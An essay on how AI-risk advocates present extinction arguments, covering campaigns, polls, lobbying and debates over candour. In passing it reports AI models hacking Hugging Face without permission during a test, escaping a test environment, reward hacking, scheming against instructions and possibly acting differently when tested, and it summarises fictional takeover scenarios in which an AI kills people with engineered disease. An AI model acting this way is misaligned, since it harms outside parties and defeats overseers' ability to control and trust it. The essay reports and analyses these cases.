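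People who agree about the facts can still want opposite responses. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and tightened its controls. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. But some advocates consider open access to powerful AI one of the dangers.

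### How an incident can be misused or explained away

News outlets described the event very differently. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) suggests rebellion, while *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) suggests an accident. Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, but the models broke in deliberately, and some of them noted that they had no permission. An advocate who says the model "escaped" should add that it broke into other computers while running on OpenAI's systems, or listeners may think it is still at large. The Engagious script also mentions deception, so a speaker who uses it should be ready to say who was deceived and how.

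The test did not ask OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, a real company, so the incident can't be fully dismissed by saying that OpenAI removed the safeguards and told its models to hack. That objection is the easiest one to make, and it is partly fair because the setting made the behaviour more likely. A day before OpenAI admitted its role, it had described another case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

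If models can recognise tests, as Coxon remarked, all such evidence is harder to interpret. When a model knows it is being tested, a doubter can say its bad behaviour was a kind of game. By the same reasoning, its good behaviour might be a performance, so the doubter would also have to give up the reassuring results.

### Predictions that fail and predictions that hold up

Advocates also lose trust when they name a date and nothing happens. In a 1999 message, Yudkowsky, the most famous advocate, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. A doubter can quote this failed prediction in one sentence.

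A less dramatic prediction has held up well. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues expected reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, to become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex. A decade later, OpenAI named reward hacking as a primary cause of the Hugging Face incident and said that its models' cheating had grown more complex as they became more capable. This prediction was easier to get right than Yudkowsky's because it had no deadline and described something that already happened in simple systems. It still helps with doubters because it shows that researchers understood the problem long before it made the news.

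Predicting extinction is risky for a speaker's reputation, because nobody would be left to give the speaker credit for being right. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10% has, by their own estimate, a 90% chance of having to explain in 2031 why it didn't happen. Pointing out then that a 10% chance usually doesn't happen will sound like an excuse to anyone who remembers only the date. It is better to state the probability at the start and also predict smaller things that people can check sooner.

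Amodei made such a prediction in 2025, when he said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Nearly six in ten British people agree, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). If he is wrong, doubters will probably take his warnings about extinction less seriously too, although the two claims are largely unrelated.

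## What happened when campaigns put extinction first?

Several campaigns since 2023 have led with extinction. Their audiences were free to ignore them, and some could change the law. But none of the campaigns had a comparison group, so they are more useful for disproving claims that an approach never works than for showing which opening works best.

### Two short statements

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It left out how AI might kill anyone, when that might happen and what governments should do, so people who disagreed about those questions could still sign it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

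*From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls the statement the most successful effort of its kind at getting public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings made people more interested in regulating AI. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the news about chatbots and suicide in August 2025. But searches are a poor measure of agreement, because someone can read about the statement in a newspaper and agree with it without looking it up.

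Governments may have reacted more than the public did. Eight days after the statement, Britain announced it would host an international summit on AI safety. But that March, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Britain might well have held the summit without the statement.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The campaign led with this demand, and the statement listed extinction last among the dangers, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and more than 100,000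 members of the public added their names, so the call for a ban didn't deter everyone. It is harder to say whether the mention of extinction attracted them, because a signatory could have had any of the listed dangers in mind.

### Two long scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story rather than a one-sentence statement. It follows a fictional American company month by month as AI takes over the company's research, then splits into two endings. In the worse one, the AI waits until robots can run the economy without people, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

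The robots in the story come from factories that governments and companies convert at wartime speed, and the weapon is a disease, so the strangest technology is the AI itself. The story also answers Yudkowsky's objection to pandemic scenarios, because the AI has its own industry before it attacks.

Critics now attacked the scenario's speed and ending rather than nanobots. titotal, who had investigated the nanobots, examined the forecasting model behind the scenario and argued that its growth curve had little support in the data. The curve would also produce very capable AI within a few years from almost any starting point. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who worries about AI himself, thought a world with such advanced AI would also have much better defences against disease and hacking. In his view, the scenario gave the new abilities to the attacker and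 hardly any to everyone else.

The title of AI 2027 was also a problem, because it named the single year its writers thought most likely for the main events, although most of them expected a longer wait. A doubter who remembers only the title will think the forecast has failed if those events don't happen in 2027.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for general readers and put their conclusion in the title. In the first part, they explain why AI might end up with goals nobody chose. Then they tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its company and spreads an engineered disease that causes cancer. The survivors come to depend on Sable for treatments and on robots for labour. Molecular machines, Yudkowsky's old example, appear only near the end, when the AI has become far more capable and less of the argument depends on them. They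 stress that the story is an illustration, not a forecast.

Sympathetic reviewers still found the story hard to believe. Alexander liked the book but thought the story was its weak part because it relied on a sudden technical breakthrough and sounded like science fiction. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk* and takes AI risk seriously, objected that the conclusion depends on an abrupt leap in ability that the book barely argues for. Adam Becker, a science writer and much more hostile reviewer, argued in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case at all.

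Some doubters also reject the idea that great intelligence brings power, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. Defenders reply that political skill is a kind of intelligence, which AI could acquire. Doubters can reasonably answer that an AI can practise manipulating people only as fast as people respond, so it may not improve at politics as quickly as it does at chess.

These complaints suggest that an advocate who leaves out nanotechnology, or raises it later, will next have to defend the speed of AI progress. They are weaker evidence about ordinary readers, because reviewers are paid to look for weak points. Trippenbach and colleagues suspected that the book's title would make most people defensive, but they did not test this. The Harvard event came closest to a test. Kestin and Soares found that a talk about the book there raised the estimates of an already worried audience.

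### How ControlAI won over legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. It asked each legislator to sign a statement that mentioned extinction in its first sentence. The first politicians and aides to see the draft said nobody would sign it with that word included.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported that one in three of the legislators ControlAI had met by mid-May 2025 signed its statement. By February 2026, ControlAI had held 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only, and more than 100 legislators had signed, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez). *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea) gives a larger figure of over 200 briefings in little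 more than a year, which probably includes other countries. By 5 May, 125 British legislators had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

García Martínez, who gave the briefings, advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction. The listener will ask how, and an unknown policy adviser then has to prove it. Handing over the 2023 statement and letting the legislator read the list of signatories worked better. One legislator remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." García Martínez explained why the signatories were worried only after that, because stories about AI escaping seemed abrupt to people who didn't yet know how AI systems are made.

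The explanation relied on lines that a legislator could repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". García Martínez also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe, and described a test in which leading models schemed against their instructions. When legislators suspected hype, the answer was that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had given up millions of dollars in shares. Among those with more basic doubts, one aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one legislator trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous.

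Legislators also wanted to know what they could do. One interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez began mentioning practical steps earlier in meetings.

A legislator can sign the statement without thinking extinction is at all likely, because its first sentence only reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. (Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed that call in 2023 and won their Nobel Prizes in 2024.) In the rest, signatories praise specialised AI, say that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules. ControlAI put extinction first, but attributed the warning to others and paired it with a modest request.

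The opening can't explain all of the growth either, because ControlAI led with much the same statement throughout. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza calculates that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the one in three that García Martínez had reported. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were slow to get, and that after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. Later signatories were therefore responding partly to the earlier ones.

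lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and says so. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. That is fair if one counts every kind of legislator, but the ranking changes if one counts only members of the House of Commons. lgonza says ControlAI's Westminster signatories were almost evenly split between the two houses, which gives about 47 MPs.

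| Campaign | What MPs backed | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI still did well for its size. It had about three people working on Parliament, while Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had a staff of more than 100. The other campaigns also started with issues that MPs already knew, and the Big Ask needed only a signature on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to little.

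ControlAI has since moved on to a stronger demand, a ban on superintelligence. It drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and that the government said it was not the right approach. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law. The campaign has won signatures and debates, but its main demand is no nearer to becoming policy.

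### Marchers and data centres

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing advanced AI, addressed the public and AI companies. On 28 February 2026 it and several other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the number of marchers at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the peak. Pull the Plug, another organiser, counted 500 over the whole day, which included a public assembly.

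The technology founder who wants campaigners to stop leading with extinction compared this march with the fight against data centres. In a small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed centre, and the project did not go ahead. The founder saw the difference between 300 marchers and 1,800 signatories as a real-life repeat of the British petition trial's result.

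The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes a minute, while marching through London takes a day. ControlAI, which also leads with extinction, is a closer match. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, over five times the number of signatures in Pennsylvania. This comparison favors ControlAI, though, because it can recruit from a whole country and the petitioners came from around one town.

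The two groups of protesters also had different chances of success. Data centre opponents were asking local officials to refuse permission for one building, while the marchers wanted the heads of several of the world's richest companies to publicly support a pause. Someone could think extinction matters much more than a noisy building and still attend only the data centre protest because it seemed more likely to succeed.

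The London march wasn't a pure test of the extinction message. Transformer describes it as a coalition of different movements, so some marchers probably came because of jobs or the power of technology companies. The march was also far larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which suggests growth from a very low base. *One year of PauseAI UK* discusses a hopeful scenario in which attendance doubles every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. Starting from 300 people, that would take nearly 12 doublings, or almost seven years, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence sooner.

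### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

The founder also thought the extinction message was failing, because public concern had collapsed while campaigners were using the message more. The evidence was the Seismic Foundation's report that concern fell from 67% to 36%. This conflicts with Trippenbach and colleagues, who describe concern as steady at about 60%.

Both claims draw on the same survey, reported in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). In June 2025, Seismic surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, about 2,000 in each of five countries. The founder cites that survey for the fall, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite the report, among other polls, for the steady figure.

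A single round of interviews can't measure a change over two years. The fall from 67% to 36% must come from comparing the 2025 answers with an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or covered different countries. The steady 60% has a similar weakness, because it comes from comparing several polls. Two polls can differ by 31 points without any change in opinion, as the differently worded polls on whether AI threatens humanity showed.

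YouGov and the Existential Risk Observatory repeated their own questions about AI and extinction and found no collapse. Those questions are not about loss of control, so the results can't confirm the 60% figure, but they make a fall by half hard to believe. Advocates shouldn't cite that fall as evidence that talking about extinction backfires.

### What else changed at the same time

The British campaign shows how hard it is to separate a message from the news around it.

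| Date | In Parliament | In the news |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2026 | More than 100 legislators have signed ControlAI's statement | Sexualised deepfakes |
| Late July 2026 | The campaign has more than 125 supporters | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces the bill to ban superintelligence | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to back the bill | Coxon's warning is still spreading |
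| 19 November | First debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI | Reports that AI agents breached government systems |

Sobel's bill can't have been a response to Coxon, since a bill takes longer than a day to prepare, but some of the later signatures may have been. García Martínez says that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI had made legislators more receptive. But news doesn't always reach them. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, says she had to scroll a long way down her news to find the Hugging Face attack.

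The way legislators make the case may have changed too. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, then quoted the head of MI5 and the 2023 statement. The parliamentary record, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), shows that he thanked ControlAI for helping with the speech. Ben Lake, the Welsh MP due to lead the November debate, spoke to the press beforehand. He began with AI's benefits, moved on to systems that had hacked companies and governments, and only then came to Coxon's warning about an existential threat (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Two examples are too few to show a trend, but Lake could cite incidents that had not yet happened when Fairfax spoke.

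### Do legislators need a different opening?

Legislators and the public seem to respond to different openings. ControlAI's staff succeeded with legislators by using a list of scientists and company heads, but warnings from company heads failed with conservatives in the Engagious groups, and the argument from expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts poll. Legislators have good reasons to care about prominent names, since they can't study every subject themselves and can point to a Nobel Prize winner if a journalist asks why they signed something so alarming.

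The setting may matter as much as the audience. Voters might react as the legislators did if given the same briefing, and a headline alone might not have moved the legislators. ControlAI's staff usually had about 45 minutes, so they could answer suspicions of hype as soon as someone raised them, which a short text can't do. They also met only people who had agreed to see them. García Martínez found that a legislator's party made less difference than a background in computing or earlier work on a related law.

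ControlAI could test which opening works better by choosing it at random. Its staff could begin half of their next 160 briefings with the 2023 statement and the other half with the Hugging Face incident, then make the same request at the end. With 80 briefings in each half, they could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 48% signing after one opening and 70% after the other. But they hold these briefings anyway, so the test would add very little work.

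## Is it honest, or wise, to leave out what one believes?

When politicians and aides told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement mentioning extinction, the group could have removed the word and campaigned on a milder statement. Advocates disagree about whether making such a change is dishonest, partly because they use words like "softening" for several different acts, some of which are harmless.

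### Four things to do with a strange belief

Suppose an advocate thinks a hostile superintelligence would probably use molecular nanotechnology, and that this technology would let it do without people. She is about to speak to a group of materials scientists.

| Act | What she does | What her listeners may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Starts with hacking and hired workers, then brings up nanotechnology | Nothing, if they stay to the end |
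| Omission | Talks about hacking and hired workers, which also worry her, and never mentions nanotechnology | That she has told them everything important she expects |
| Substitution | Says she is worried because an AI could start a pandemic, though she thinks an AI that still needed people wouldn't | That the pandemic is what convinced her |
| False statement | Says she doesn't believe in nanobots when someone asks | That she agrees with them about the physics |

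Every talk leaves something out, so an omission misleads people only when they would have wanted to know the missing part. It is worse for an advocate to replace her real reasons with an argument she doesn't hold. If she tells a story about a pandemic and a scientist in the audience shows that it doesn't work, her beliefs won't change, because they never depended on it, and the scientist will have wasted time refuting it.

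Whether a speaker can honestly leave out an argument depends partly on whether the speaker believes it. leplen doubted that nanotechnology was practical, so leplen could leave it out of a talk on AI risk without hiding anything.

### The case for saying the strange part

In 2022 a reader of *AGI Ruin* complained in the comments that advocates underestimate how much science-fiction technology puts people off. Someone defending candour replied that if humanity can't talk about things that sound like science fiction, "then we just die". AI matters largely because it could produce other new technologies, so discussing only familiar ones would miss much of the danger.

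The defender was arguing against a plan to start with normal-sounding dangers and bring in the strange ones once people are convinced. One objection was that nobody controls the order in which people meet these ideas, because newcomers and experts read the same posts and papers. A speaker has more control in a private briefing, but a legislator's aide can look up the speaker afterwards and find the strange claims, just as Émile Torres easily found "diamondoid bacteria".

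The defender also called the plan dishonest or manipulative, and expected it to damage trust among advocates themselves. That seems too harsh a judgment of everyone who starts with the easy part. Mathematics teachers start there too, and they answer truthfully when a pupil asks what comes next. Starting with the easy part becomes manipulative when the speaker would dodge that question.

A better objection is that many of the central arguments have no normal-sounding version. One example is Yudkowsky's complaint about pandemics, which is that a pandemic would leave the AI with nobody to run its power stations. An advocate who planned only to reorder the arguments, but is determined to sound normal, has to leave out such a step or replace it with a weaker argument.

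The defender thought softened arguments would also drive away sharp listeners, who can tell when a weak argument has been polished for effect. The example of leplen complicates both sides' views, because the strange claim itself put off this sharp reader, but a good explanation of it might not have. Nobody has measured how many listeners each approach loses.

The last objection was to a related plan, in which researchers keep the whole field respectable now and turn to the strange dangers later. The defender asked what would make them turn, and feared that by then the field would be full of false beliefs and irrelevant work. Organisations can change direction, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did when it moved its priority from technical research to policy and communications. But MIRI's staff already accepted the strange claims, and people who had joined the field because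 of milder ones might not.

Another commenter replied that nobody was asking advocates to misrepresent their beliefs, only to introduce them gently. This commenter wasn't convinced that nanotechnology would work. Since the argument needs only one workable route to a takeover, they thought it wise to use the most plausible one, while still saying that something much smarter than people would probably do stranger things.

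The defender offered a compromise for a very similar case, in which a speaker expects nanotechnology to matter but doesn't need it for the argument. The speaker would be patient, ask what the listener thinks, show the reasoning and admit that the belief sounds weird. They would "at least mention nanotech", even if they spent the time on something else.

The advocate facing the materials scientists could say that she expects AI to invent something like molecular machines, that many chemists think this impossible, and that her argument doesn't depend on it, before moving on to hacking and hired workers. The disclosure takes about ten seconds and gives her listeners a true picture of what she thinks. Some of them may still stop listening at the word "molecular", and nobody has tested how such a brief mention compares with leaving the belief out.

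She also has to be right that her argument works without nanotechnology. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that the means of takeover don't matter, because an AI much smarter than people will do what it wants, whether that takes a day or a hundred years. An advocate who agrees can honestly call nanotechnology a side issue. Yudkowsky would find this harder to say honestly, because his argument depends on nanotechnology or something equally powerful.

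### Weirdness points

Peter Hurford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, popularised the idea that each person has a limited number of "weirdness points". On this view, listeners tolerate only so much strangeness from one speaker, so the speaker should save it for what matters most. The economist Robin Hanson had already advised contrarians to conform in most ways and differ in a few carefully chosen ones.

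Audiences will accept only so many unusual claims from one speaker, which is a good reason to leave nanotechnology, cryonics and any unusual views on diet out of a talk, but not to leave out extinction. For an advocate who thinks extinction is the main danger, the purpose of omitting the other topics is to get a hearing for that belief, and talking only about jobs defeats that purpose.

The idea also treats the supply of points as fixed, although claims seem less strange as people hear them more often. In a forum discussion of weirdness, one reader suggested that advocates also think about "winning familiarity points". MIRI calls candour a good default, partly because it hopes that honest talk will bring its main ideas into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. If that works, each advocate who speaks up makes it easier for the next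 one to do so.

MIRI's goal gives it another reason to be candid. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, by Gretta Duleba, says the institute wants to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and that it believes nothing less will save humanity. It contrasts this goal with the compromises policymakers usually make. A legislator who has never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction has no reason to support a worldwide shutdown, so MIRI would gain very little by leaving that argument out. An organisation that wants independent audits has more to gain from a milder message.

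### Is a softened message a lie?

Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, make the harshest charge. They had met many people who thought the race to build AI as capable as humans should stop but considered a stop infeasible. In public, these people argued for something milder, chose their words tactically and took care never to say anything false. Leahy and Gabe call this lying because, in their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

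Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Many safety researchers endorsed these policies loudly and said only in private that they would rather stop AI development. As a result, Leahy and Gabe say, people told them that only a minority of the safety community wanted a stop, and companies used this against them, so each researcher's silence made it harder for others to speak out.

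The most popular reply, from a reader called Daniel, was that this isn't what "lying" means. Hiding beliefs can be misleading, and some people would call it a lie by omission, but most people don't think it is as bad as saying something false. He also defended people who campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20 elsewhere.

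Daniel is right about the word, but Leahy and Gabe could replace "lying" with "misleading" and keep most of their complaint. The condition at the end of the wage example is also the one they say people failed to meet. A researcher who says "I'd rather we stopped, but this policy is better than nothing" misleads nobody, but one who says only that the policy is good leaves a politician to assume that researchers are content for the race to continue.

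It is hard to tell how common this was, because Leahy and Gabe rely on private conversations that others cannot check. They also say that candour is right even when it seems to raise the chance of disaster, partly because tactical silence has more side effects than people expect. A reader can accept that moral rule and still doubt the prediction about side effects.

### Soares on courage

Nate Soares, MIRI's head, thinks the penalty advocates fear for speaking candidly is mostly imaginary. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. "My worries are much bigger than that", the official answered, and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting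 within three years.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. He suggests telling a senator what you believe, adding that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offering to work together in the meantime where your interests overlap. He considers it cowardly for someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger to say "we can all agree" that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons from AI, but not for someone who mainly fears bioweapons.

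He also objects when people who think the danger is large say that even a small chance deserves attention. This misstates what they believe, though it sounds modest. It may also fail to persuade. One commenter had noticed that readers hostile to effective altruism often think the movement's whole case rests on a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, and regard this as a trick.

The best evidence Soares offers is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But famous people they emailed without an introduction seldom answered, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would do so publicly. Evidently, elected officials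 still thought they would be penalized for praising it openly. ControlAI's 125 signatures are better evidence for Soares, since those legislators signed a sentence about extinction.

Soares is less convincing about SB 1047, the Californian bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped to write the bill thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz described regulation as a handicap in the race with China, while J. D. Vance described it as a gift to the biggest technology companies. In his view, neither had understood that the issue was extinction. He also thought the bill's modest demands looked "fishy", because people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for more than annual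 reports. He admits that the veto fitted both his view and his friend's, so it couldn't show which was right.

Buck, a commenter who is also worried about AI takeover, defended the moderate bill. He thought the bill as written would have reduced the risk, and that a stricter version would have been easier to attack. He couldn't see who would have switched to supporting a stricter version, and he was certain that the companies and investors that had lobbied against the moderate one wouldn't have. He thought that if politicians had become more receptive since then, it was almost entirely because AI had improved.

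Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, one aimed at extinction. He recalled saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The two men disagree mainly about whether a bill that fails can still do good, and less about what could have passed. Soares thinks SB 1047 led people to believe that yearly paperwork could more or less deal with the problem.

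Buck also warned that if a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they find it harder to voice their doubts. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take what people have. An advocate can signal this and still say everything Soares wants said.

### When the moderate view is the real one

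The charge of cowardice assumes that moderate speakers privately believe something stronger, and many of them don't. One commenter, who puts the risk at around 25%, said they couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". At that level of risk, they argued, a movement to stop AI would make things much worse in many possible futures, so they would first want to know what the movement was asking for. They compared the announcement to Iranian leftists' confident claim that the Shah's regime should end. The leftists were right in a sense, but the possible outcomes varied too much for that to be a good thing to campaign on.

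Another commenter said that many people in this position do wish AI development would stop, and worry only about a badly designed stop. But their qualifications can hide that wish, and outsiders hear them saying that stopping is naive. The commenter with the 25% estimate agreed that they had sometimes made this mistake, and was trying to say more often that they wished people just wouldn't build such systems.

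Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, had a similar dispute in 2026, when he criticised a culture of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" at Anthropic and around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. His opponent replied that these people don't call the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different from you". Bensinger said he had never asked them to call it hopeless. He wanted Anthropic's typical public statement to convey how dangerous its leaders think the technology is, but he thought the typical statement conveyed business as usual.

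One of Bensinger's examples fits the table of four acts fairly well. He quotes Dario Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks are "abstract and distant", and that it may be best to approach them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". A plan to start with the nearer dangers isn't underhand when the speaker announces it, and many advocates of moderate messages would agree. Bensinger's stronger complaint is about the word "distant", since Amodei expects very powerful AI within a few years. If so, the problem is Amodei's description of the risks rather than the order in which he raises them.

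Critics can also see concealment where there is none. Bensinger took a reviewer's short comments on Yudkowsky and Soares's book to mean that the reviewer thought AI safety was going well. Buck pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important". By Buck's account, the reviewer put that risk at perhaps 5%, thought this far too high, and considered the companies reckless. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. If someone who reads about AI risk for a living can make this mistake, so can a legislator, and this is a reason for moderates to state their worries plainly too.

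### When an omission changes the policy

In 2013 a commenter in leplen's thread drew a four-box grid to separate whether nanotechnology would win support from whether it would work.

| What the forum is trying to do | If leplen is right to dismiss nanotechnology | If leplen is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Win support | Drop it | Drop it only if the same policies are right either way |
| Find the truth | Learn where Drexler's *Nanosystems* goes wrong, which a report of one reader's reaction can't teach | Ignore the reaction, or the forum will talk itself out of a true belief |

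The commenter described the top row as a place where it's acceptable to say false things for a good cause, but leplen had only proposed leaving something out. Still, the top right box contains the most useful idea in the thread. If people would need to do the same things about AI with or without nanotechnology, an advocate can leave nanotechnology out without harm. If the right policies differ, people who have heard only the softened case may end up opposing the measures they need.

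Leaving out nanotechnology passes this test if the advocate wants to halt AI development, because a halt would prevent an AI that uses molecular machines as well as one that hires people. The omission passes less easily if the advocate wants better defences. Ricón's limited AI needs a great many robots, so a listener who has heard only his version might reasonably propose guarding data centres and watching robot factories. Those measures would do little against an AI that could build its own industry in a week, but the listener might think they made a halt unnecessary.

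Leaving out loss of control does far more damage. Suppose an advocate persuades a legislator that AI is dangerous by telling her only that terrorists could use it to design a disease. She becomes a keen supporter of screening DNA orders. A colleague then proposes a limit on AI development, the policy the advocate cares about most, and she votes against it. Nobody has told her that an AI might act against people on its own, so as far as she knows, the danger comes from terrorists and screening deals with it.

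Screening DNA orders wouldn't cover the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, although that scenario also begins with an AI ordering DNA by email. A check for known diseases would probably not flag the ingredients of a machine that nobody had seen before.

Whether the advocate made a mistake depends on what he believes. Suppose he puts the risk of a catastrophe from engineered disease at 2%, and screening would halve it. Suppose also that a limit on development would halve the risk from loss of control. The table uses invented chances of success for three messages.

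| Message | Chance of winning screening | Chance of winning a limit | Risk removed if loss of control is a 10% risk | Risk removed if it is a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease only | 50% | 0% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Loss of control first, with a demand for both measures together | 10% | 10% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Screening now, with a plain statement that he has a larger worry | 40% | 5% | 0.65 points | 0.45 points |

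Talking only about disease wins most often, but it is the worst of the three if he thinks loss of control is a 10% risk and the best if he thinks it is a 2% risk. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about tactics, and neither side is necessarily cowardly or reckless.

The third message is what Soares suggests saying to a senator. It does well here because the plain statement is assumed to reduce support for screening by only ten points, though nobody has measured the real drop. If the drop were 30 points, this message would reduce risk by at most 0.45 points, less than talking about disease alone.

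Some advocates recruit people on a milder issue and hope to explain extinction later. A commenter on Soares's post had tried this for about a year at PauseAI, expecting recruits to follow the path of people who go vegan for the environment and later accept the moral arguments. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants extinction at the centre of everything PauseAI does, including a protest over safety promises that they say Google DeepMind had broken. This is one person's experience, and artists may just have wanted a campaign about art, but it suggests that hiding the main worry doesn't guarantee support.

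The table also covers only one meeting, and advocates usually need to come back. Soares worries that those who talk only about engineered disease are using up credibility they will need later. If the advocate returns a year later to say that AI is on course to kill everyone, the legislator will want to know why he didn't mention it the first time.
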